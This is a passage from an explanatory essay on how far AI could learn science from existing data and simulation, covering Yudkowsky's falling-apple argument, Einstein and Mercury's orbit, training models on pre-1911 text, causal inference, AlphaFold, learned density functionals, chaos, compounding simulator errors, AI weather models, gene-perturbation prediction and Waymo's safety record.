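Even an accurate measurement can be misleading if conditions in the automated test differ from those that matter. GPT-5's mixtures were tested in tiny wells, which probably let in less oxygen than the larger tubes used for the earlier recipe. The mixture that reached $422 per gram made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells. Another mixture made more in the wells (0.78) but less in tubes (2.77). The team found this out because staff retested the most promising mixtures in tubes by hand.

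## How much can be learned from data that already exist

An AI that finds an answer in old records does not have to wait for an experiment. Yudkowsky's falling apple has become a standard example in the debate over how often this could happen.

### Three frames of a falling apple

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time and falling objects follow the curves. Yudkowsky wrote in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence would be considering this theory after three webcam frames, although it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He added that the AI might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

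This could mean only that the AI would think of the theory. Yudkowsky's argument fits that reading, since he points out that Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein needed them. But if mathematicians can develop such ideas without data, the apple adds little, and the example doesn't show how much evidence a better thinker needs.

The claim could also mean that the frames would give the AI reason to rank general relativity above the countless other theories it could invent. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reads the claim this way and argues that it is wrong.

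Three frames do contain some physics. If the apple's positions are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the time between frames is t, its acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

In a video shot at 30 frames a second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further between each pair of frames than between the pair before, a difference that a webcam could show. A few more frames would suggest that the acceleration is constant. After that, each new frame adds almost no information, because an AI could already have predicted it.

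The frames don't show why the apple accelerates. To explain it with Newton's theory, in which every mass attracts every other, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lies below the picture. titotal lists simpler explanations, such as a camera inside an accelerating spaceship, or ground that exerts a constant force on everything. Two apples falling side by side would even seem to be evidence against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other.

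The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Newton's formula for the force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal's essay mistakenly uses roughly the same number for the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Dividing by 0.1 kg gives about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², so each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, instead of the essay's 0.1 nanometres. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, instead of the essay's five days.

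The correction doesn't change the argument. By the essay's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side could alter the airflow so that it always pushes them slightly together. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798 using heavy lead balls, a bar hanging from a wire that a tiny force could twist, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

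Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's would be even harder. For an apple falling near the ground, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. That difference is too small to see in the frames, so by Bayes' rule the frames don't change the odds between the two theories.

Some readers who defended Yudkowsky built on this point. They argued that if the frames can't be evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's either, the choice depends on which theory is simpler, and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's about as simple. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, and that general relativity looks natural only to someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity.

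Other readers thought the fall was the least informative part of the video. Shadows, reflections and the coloured fringes made by a lens might reveal the laws of light, and those laws could lead to relativity. This is a better route than studying the fall, but a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, which is too few to reconstruct its spectrum. Some also noted that the equations of general relativity would fit in a kilobyte, while an image can hold megabytes. But the size of an image doesn't show how much of its data concerns gravity. The AI's explanation would also have to cover the camera, the light and the apple, which could take much longer to describe than the law of gravity.

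The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, drawn by programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

The stronger reading therefore looks false for three frames. Yudkowsky's wider claim, that people waste most of their evidence, doesn't depend on that reading. titotal agrees that a real AI would have far more data and could use it much faster than people did.

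### How Einstein used old data

Einstein's work is a fairer test, because he found the theory mostly by thinking about existing results. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes the evidence he had. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. This is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for a change in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion and found none.

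Astronomers also knew of one anomaly. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly with each orbit. After they accounted for the pull of the other planets, 43 arcseconds of this movement per century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some suspected an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

General relativity predicts an extra shift per orbit, in radians, of

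6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the longest diameter of Mercury's orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. The formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula before Einstein began, and he could not adjust any of them to improve the match.

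Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that these data did not compel anyone to develop general relativity. Newton's law was so accurate that replacing it would have done little to reduce prediction errors, and a program designed only to reduce them might have added Vulcan instead. Einstein was troubled by a conflict between ideas, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electricity and magnetism worked through fields. In 1907 he realised that acceleration mimics gravity. General relativity grew from this idea, which is close to the example of the accelerating spaceship that explains the apple's motion without any attraction.

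By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost reached the right equations for general relativity, but they abandoned that approach because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took about two years to return to it, and he presented the final equations on 25 November 1915. A better mathematician could have saved most of those two years without any new measurement. This is good evidence for the power of reasoning, but in the formula T = W/s + n × d, better reasoning would have shortened only the thinking time, W/s, and not reduced the number of experiments, n.

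General relativity also made an untested prediction, that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a Newtonian estimate. On 29 May 1919, teams organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that their positions had shifted by about that much. The measurement could have exposed a mistake, because the estimate Einstein published in 1911 was only about half the later value.

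Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that it took eight years to test general relativity on new data. It actually took three and a half years from the final equations to the 1919 eclipse. Eight years is right only when counted from 1911, before the theory existed. They mainly argue that the wait blocked no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. They think scientists insist on new observations only for help in guarding against hindsight and cheating. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) takes the usual scientific position that explaining a known result carries less weight than predicting a new one.

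Old data can be strong evidence for a new theory, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on when the data were collected. For example, Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts from the known planets, and some astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Suppose they could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to produce any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100, all equally plausible. The probability of 43 would then be 1% under the Vulcan hypothesis, compared with nearly 100% under general relativity. The measurement therefore favours general relativity by about 100 to 1.

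But this calculation assumes that nobody selected the theory because it matched. If an AI invents a million theories that each predict a random whole number from 1 to 100, about 10,000 of them will predict 43. A fast AI can try more theories than any person, so it is more likely to find one that matches by chance. It could guard against this without a new experiment by setting aside some of the old data during its search and using them as a test afterwards.

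### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did. He made the proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that passed this test would count as artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities of humans. The model would have a head start, since by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea about acceleration and gravity.

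*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), by Zhang Jiaxin in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, summarises a *Nature* report on attempts at this kind of test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. But most of its answers imitated old physics books without any sign of understanding, and it did not find relativity.

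These models are small. *GPT-1905*, a related model with a 1905 cutoff, has 3.29 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 40 billion tokens, or fragments of words. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own model, the largest they knew of, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Given examples of modern computer programs, it could write only very simple ones. In its best-known success, it wrote a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program.

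Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model failed to derive relativity, the old data could be insufficient or the model could be too weak. The strongest AIs of 2026 reason far better, but they were trained on text about relativity, so testing them wouldn't show whether the old data were enough.

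Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult. The 1930 model had learned from such text that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, it must have been trained on later text. Passing this check doesn't rule out a leak, because a model may fail to recall later text it was trained on.

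Another option is to give a modern model the evidence with the names removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. An OpenAI model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it didn't. But it scored 100% on relativity even without names, because it could recognise the theory from its algebra.

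Researchers have proposed tests that avoid famous theories. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose a past breakthrough that the AI system has not seen, and give the system only the knowledge that came before it. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (June 2026), the British research agency ARIA instead described testing whether AI can infer the rules of invented universes, since no textbook contains them.

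One experiment shows that a model can fail even when the data are good enough. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model learned some of the patterns, but it used a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan doesn't think this limits AI in general. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

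### Telling cause from effect

Even a perfect reasoner can't learn some things by watching. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people records who sleeps badly and who is anxious.

| | Anxious | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 400 | 100 |
| Sleeps well | 100 | 400 |

The numbers in the table could arise because bad sleep causes anxiety. Half the people might sleep badly for unrelated reasons, with 80% of them becoming anxious, compared with 20% of those who sleep well. The same numbers would result if anxiety caused bad sleep, with half the people anxious for unrelated reasons and 80% of them sleeping badly, compared with 20% of the calm people. A hidden third factor, such as drinking a lot of coffee, could also produce these numbers by making people both anxious and sleepless.

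The survey results are equally probable under all three explanations, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and would still be 1 if a billion people were surveyed. Treating people would change the ratio, and the next table shows what would happen if a doctor could make all 1,000 people sleep well, or make all of them calm.

| True explanation | Anxious after everyone sleeps well | Sleeping badly after everyone is calm |
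|---|---|---|
| Bad sleep causes anxiety | 200 | 500 |
| Anxiety causes bad sleep | 500 | 200 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 500 | 500 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(anxious | sleeps well) is the share of anxious people among those who happen to sleep well, which is 20% under all three explanations. P(anxious | do(sleeps well)) is the share who would be anxious if someone made everyone sleep well, which is 20% under the first explanation and 50% under the other two. A doctor who confused the two might give 1,000 people sleeping pills for no benefit.

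This example is deliberately extreme, and richer records can often distinguish between the possible explanations. If a diary shows that the bad nights always came first, anxiety probably didn't cause them, although coffee still might have. Data on coffee drinking would help test that, but only if someone had recorded it.

### Experiments that nobody planned

Sometimes an event makes the change an experimenter would have made, which is called a natural experiment. Suppose night-time roadworks keep everyone on one street awake for a month. If bad sleep causes anxiety, about 80% of the residents should become anxious. Under the other two explanations, about 50% should be anxious, as before. An AI with access to old health records and roadwork schedules could check this without disturbing anyone.

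During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets. One had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the other still drew dirty water. The physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with the dirty water, compared with 37 per 10,000 for the cleaner supply. Both companies served rich and poor households, so differences between neighbourhoods could not easily explain the gap.

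Natural experiments can also help with drugs. People born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene have unusually low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, which gave drug companies a good reason to block the protein the gene makes. The companies still had to find molecules that did this safely and test them in patients.

The method works only if the event changed nothing else that affects the outcome. Noise from roadworks, for example, might make people anxious even if they slept well. The method also depends on luck, because the right change has to have happened and someone has to have recorded the results.

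The 1919 eclipse was a similar case. The Sun's ordinary motion put it in front of a group of stars, which nobody could have arranged, and the Moon blocked its glare. Astronomers then compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere. This wasn't an experiment in the sense of deliberately changing something, but they still had to wait for the eclipse and go out to photograph it.

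### AlphaFold and the work behind its data

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known example of what AI can learn from existing data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, calls predicting that shape a grand challenge and one of the "root node" bottlenecks in science.

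AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, compared a protein's sequence of amino acids with related sequences from other species. If two parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when a matching mutation occurs in the other. Parts that change together are therefore a clue to which parts are close. In effect, the sequences contain the results of billions of years of natural experiments. A neural network, trained to match shapes that laboratories had measured, used these clues to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape.

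AlphaFold 2's developers tested it in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. It has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured in that time.

The data used to train AlphaFold took decades to collect. Researchers worked out the first protein structure in 1958, and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000. Determining a single structure could take months or years. If each took one person only six months, all of them together would take about 85,000 person-years.

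AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. Biologists had the data but could not make these predictions, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the data came from an enormous number of experiments, as Kelly would point out. A better learner might have needed fewer experiments. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, did almost as well in the first stage of training with about 10,000 structures as with the full set. The archive reached that size around the end of the 1990s, though databases of gene sequences were much smaller then.

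Few other fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. The roughly 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold are precise and share a common format, and each is an example of the exact answer the program has to give. Medicine has no comparable record of what 170,000 new drugs each did to patients over a year.

Existing data can also be useful when they are scattered and badly labelled. The coded letter of 1809 that GPT-6 Astra decoded in 2026 was published in a French army journal in 1969. Live Science reports that a historian had catalogued a partial key to the code under the name of a General Grammont, possibly a mistake for Marmont, the marshal meant to receive the letter. Historians could be fairly confident in the result without new evidence because they have the letter in which Napoleon told his stepson what the coded message should contain.

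## When a simulation is accurate enough to rely on

An AI that can't find an answer in existing records might compute it with a simulator instead. Timothy Lee, replying in Understanding AI to Isaac King's argument from chess, objects that an accurate simulator needs the same real-world data it was meant to replace. Chess played on a computer is still the real game, but driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

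No simulator can follow every atom, so its builders must decide what to leave out. To decide well, they need to know how the real system behaves, and especially how it fails. Lee thinks this makes simulators least useful for failures nobody has seen yet. If engineers know that sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course, they can add sloshing to the simulator, but they could equally well design a better tank. If they don't know, they will probably overlook sloshing in both the tank design and the simulator, so the simulation won't reveal the problem.

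That argument is weaker for simulators that start from general laws, because they can produce effects their builders didn't expect, though only effects that follow from what the builders put in. Sloshing follows from the ordinary equations of fluid motion, so it will appear in any simulator that treats the fuel as a liquid, but never in one that treats the fuel as a fixed weight.

One commenter on Understanding AI, apparently the reader Lee was answering, agreed with Lee that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations. They disagreed about how much better than human simulations these could be. That depends on the cost of computing, chaos, how errors build up and what the AI knows about the starting conditions.

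### The cost of an exact calculation

For some problems, we fully know the laws and lack only computing power. The computational physicist titotal uses the band gap to show how severe that shortage can be. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, and the band gap is a range of energies that none of them can have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long a computer would take to predict the band gap of any given material to within 1%.

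Solving Schrödinger's equation exactly is hopeless even for table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons, whose positions are described by 84 coordinates. At just ten values per coordinate, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, or about 10,000 for every atom in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The simplest common one, called LDA, treats the electrons near each point as if they were part of a gas with uniform density. Its computation grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. A more accurate method, called GW, describes in more detail how the electrons affect each other, and its computation grows as N⁴. Suppose a computer with 128 processor cores needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons. If the two methods differ only in how their computation grows, the times are as follows.

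| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even with 1,000 times the computing power, a physicist could simulate only ten times as many electrons in the same time using LDA, and only 5.6 times as many using GW.

Even with enough time, neither method is accurate enough. LDA often gives less than half the true band gap. GW is much better, but in the comparison titotal cites, the most complete version of GW was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee 1% accuracy for every material in a practical amount of time.

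An AI might find a better method, but titotal saw no reason to assume it would, because mathematics may limit how accurate a fast method can be. Most machine learning in the field trained networks to imitate existing approximations, which made the calculations faster but reproduced the approximations' errors. titotal acknowledged that machine learning might also improve the approximations themselves, and researchers have since tried this.

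### Skala, a learned approximation

LDA belongs to a family of methods called density functional theory. These methods use only the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on three coordinates, instead of following all 84 coordinates of salt's 28 electrons. In principle this loses no accuracy, but one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation term, has no known exact formula that a computer could use. Physicists have written hundreds of approximate formulas for it, and the more accurate ones have usually taken longer to compute.

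*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft Research that computes this term. The team trained it on about 400,000 differences in energy, such as the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, its overall error in energy was 2.80 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best established formula they tested. That formula is a hybrid, a type that takes roughly three to six times as long as Skala to compute this part of the energy.

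Chemists generally want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole before they trust a prediction about a reaction. Skala's error was 0.92 on one test, the splitting of 183 fairly simple molecules into atoms, but higher on the collection as a whole. Some formulas from 2026 that are partly neural networks have reported overall errors as low as 2.47, but their developers trained them on parts of the same collection, so the comparison favors them.

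Most of Skala's training data came from other calculations, which matters for Lee's objection. The team used very slow methods that work only for small molecules but agree with experiments to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, so nobody had to make 400,000 substances in a laboratory. An accurate but slow simulator can produce the training data for a fast one, and experiments are then needed mainly to confirm that the slow one is accurate.

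Skala's accuracy still depended on the choice of training data. When the team trained it only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than fairly simple formulas do. After the team added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, it matched or beat the best hybrids.

In September 2026 a separate team tested Skala on titotal's own example. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues used it to calculate the band gaps of 15 crystals, although its training data contained no crystals. Skala's average error was 0.43 electronvolts, compared with 1.41 for LDA and 0.435 for HSE, a popular hybrid. Its error rose to 0.78 with a common shortcut that leaves out the inner electrons.

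Machine learning has therefore improved accuracy as well as speed, but Skala is still far from titotal's target. Diamond's band gap is about 5.5 electronvolts, and 1% of that is 0.055, about an eighth of Skala's average error. The team had also given the program the measured positions of the atoms. When Skala predicted the spacing of atoms in ten solids, all ten predictions were too small, by 1.5% to 2% on average. Averaging more results would not remove an error that is always in the same direction. One possible cause is the lack of crystals in the training data, and the team suggests adding accurate calculations on crystals.

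### Chaos

Computing power and good formulas don't help much with the chaotic systems that Amodei described, in which small errors keep growing. If the starting error is e and it doubles every k days, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit L, which takes

t = k × log₂(L/e) days

If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40.

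The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. An error in the position of one cloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a whole storm system, so each improvement in fine detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements. Meteorologists have usually placed the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

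In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged that figure with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until the results fitted the weather that had actually followed. The adjusted forecasts had some skill for more than 30 days. Some adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting conditions helped another AI model much less. The result suggests that the limit may lie beyond two weeks, but forecasters can't use this method to predict that far ahead, because it relies on weather that hasn't happened yet.

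Chaos rules out only some predictions. We can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but we can predict that June will be warmer than January. An AI also doesn't need a long forecast if it can correct its course along the way, as a driver does by adjusting the steering wheel during the trip.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Even without chaos, a simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong by the end. The simulation lemma, a result from the theory of reinforcement learning, puts a limit on the damage. Suppose that a simulated run and a real run have matched so far, and that the chance of their separating at the next step is at most ε. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is at most tε. If a plan can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step, the simulator's estimate for step t is wrong by at most tε points on average.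 Over H steps, the total error is at most

ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

This is roughly εH²/2, so a plan ten times as long can have an error 100 times as large. If ε is one in 1,000, the error is at most about 0.5% of the maximum score for a plan of ten steps, 5% for 100 steps and 50% for 1,000 steps.

These are worst cases. Errors can cancel, and in some systems they shrink over time. For example, a ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands. But the lemma also requires ε to hold in every situation the plan leads to. A learned world model is usually accurate in situations like those in its recordings, and a new plan may lead to different ones.

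A program that searches for the best plan makes this worse, because it tends to choose plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 100 points, and the simulator scores each one with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 132. With a million such plans, the highest score will be about 149, even though the plan that gets it is still worth only 100.

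Searching for the best-scoring plan still helps if the plans really do differ. Suppose their true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulation's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans will then score about 146 but be worth about 123 on average, so half the apparent gain is real.

A fault in a simulator can do far more harm than random errors like these. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim in a simulated fluid, keeping the fastest of each generation. The simulator computed rapid movements inaccurately, so some creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts very quickly, a way of swimming that would not work in real water. The search kept these creatures because they were the fastest.

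Researchers can limit the problem in several ways. Dreamer 4's developers penalised behaviour that strayed too far from that of the recorded players. Other teams simulate only a few steps at a time and restart from real measurements, or train several world models and distrust plans on which the models disagree. All of these methods keep the AI close to what people have already recorded, which is a drawback when the aim is to discover something new.

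### Unknown starting conditions

Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Lee imagines that Xi Jinping wants an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. Even if a computer could simulate millions of soldiers and civilians, someone would have to supply the number and location of Taiwan's troops, details of any secret weapons, the morale of soldiers on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervening. An AI can't derive these facts from the laws of physics, and China can't hold practice invasions to collect data.

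Lee thinks many ordinary problems are similar. Running a company or negotiating a contract depends largely on what other people will do, and nobody has much data on what those people are thinking.

titotal makes the same point about a lump of silicon. Even someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly could not calculate the lump's band gap without knowing its temperature, its pressure and which impurities it contains.

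But finding out a starting condition often takes only an observation, which can be much quicker than an experiment. A chemist can analyse the silicon, and a satellite can photograph a military base. An AI can also run the simulation many times with different guesses for the missing facts. If the same plan works every time, the missing facts don't matter. If it works only some of the time, comparing the runs can show which fact is most worth finding out. Lee's hardest cases are those in which people hide the answer or don't yet know how they will react.

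### Weather forecasting

AI weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes of learned simulation, even though weather is chaotic. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of weather records and tested it on later weather. GraphCast can produce a ten-day global forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, each combining a quantity such as temperature, a height in the atmosphere and a number of days ahead.

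A later model, GenCast, produces a set of possible forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is. It makes each 15-day forecast in eight minutes, and a weather centre can make many at once on separate chips. GenCast beat the leading conventional system of this kind on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

Weather forecasters are unusually well placed to build a simulator because they have decades of detailed records and soon learn how accurate each forecast was. They also start every forecast from fresh measurements, so yesterday's errors don't keep growing.

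A model can be accurate on average and still have a serious weakness. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, the model from Anandkumar's team, after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from its training data. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, the most violent kind, because it had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm can become.

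In another version, the team removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean region. The model could then forecast them there with some skill, because the data still included similar storms elsewhere. A learned simulator can therefore forecast a familiar kind of event in a new place, but it is much less reliable for a kind of event that is missing from its data.

### Predicting what a gene does

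Biologists want a simulator that predicts how a cell responds to turning a gene up or down. Drug companies could use it to compare possible targets before growing any cells. Several teams have trained large neural networks on gene activity in millions of single cells, partly for this purpose.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such networks and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared them with rules so simple that nobody would call them models of a cell. In one test they used data from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes separately and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The simplest useful rule just adds the two separate effects:

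activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Suppose another gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is normally 10, but rises to 12 when A is turned up and to 13 when B is turned up. The rule adds the two increases and predicts 15 when both are turned up. Every network made larger errors than this rule, even though the rule uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule must fail when two genes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Predicting these interactions is a good reason to want a simulator, but none of the networks was better at finding them than a rule that assumed the cell would not change at all.

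The team also tested the networks on genes that had not been turned up or down in the training experiments. No network consistently beat the average of the training results. The best method was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Training on huge collections of data from mostly undisturbed cells helped very little. Such data show which genes tend to be active together, whereas experiments show how changing one gene affects the rest.

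Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, most of them cancerous, but other teams found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best neural networks. *Systema* compared three leading methods with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages performed about as well as the leading methods.

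By 2026 the evidence was less clear. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that several newer comparisons use measures on which the large networks do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. A network could have a low average error across 1,000 genes and still miss the one change that makes a drug toxic. Researchers have also made the tests stricter. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, for example, includes simple rules for the networks to beat in each task.

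### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

Lee used Waymo to show both the value and the limits of simulation. By 2021, Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Writing shortly after November 2023, Lee accepted that the cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But they sometimes mishandled unusual traffic patterns, had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and did not yet carry passengers on freeways. He concluded that the software did not seem superhuman. His explanation was that simulating a police officer directing traffic means simulating the officer's brain as well as the body.

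The evidence on crashes has become much stronger since then. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses public crash reports that other researchers can check. The human figure includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

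On city streets, then, Lee's doubt about superhuman driving looks out of date, at least for avoiding injuries. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulation. The software also had far more real driving to learn from, and a car in a confusing situation can request advice from a human.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, had called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In May 2026 Waymo paused the rides, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, as Engadget recounts in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*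 (2026).

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

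Lee had listed these kinds of situations. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco similarly said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". Away from freeways, cars have also passed stopped school buses and entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A CNN analysis, described in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, found hundreds of reported incidents in which cars struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful.

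None of these reports shows whether Waymo's simulator was at fault. It may have lacked realistic construction closures, or the cars may have failed for some other reason. But the November incidents came after Waymo had tried to correct the problem. Its tests, whatever the mix of simulated and real, did not reveal that the cars would still drive into closures.

The low crash rate and the freeway ban are compatible. A large fleet often meets drivers who run red lights, so engineers can check their simulator against many real examples. Construction closures are less common, and each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers. A car can also drive into a closure without hitting anyone, so the fault might not show up in the crash rate.

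### When simulation has earned trust

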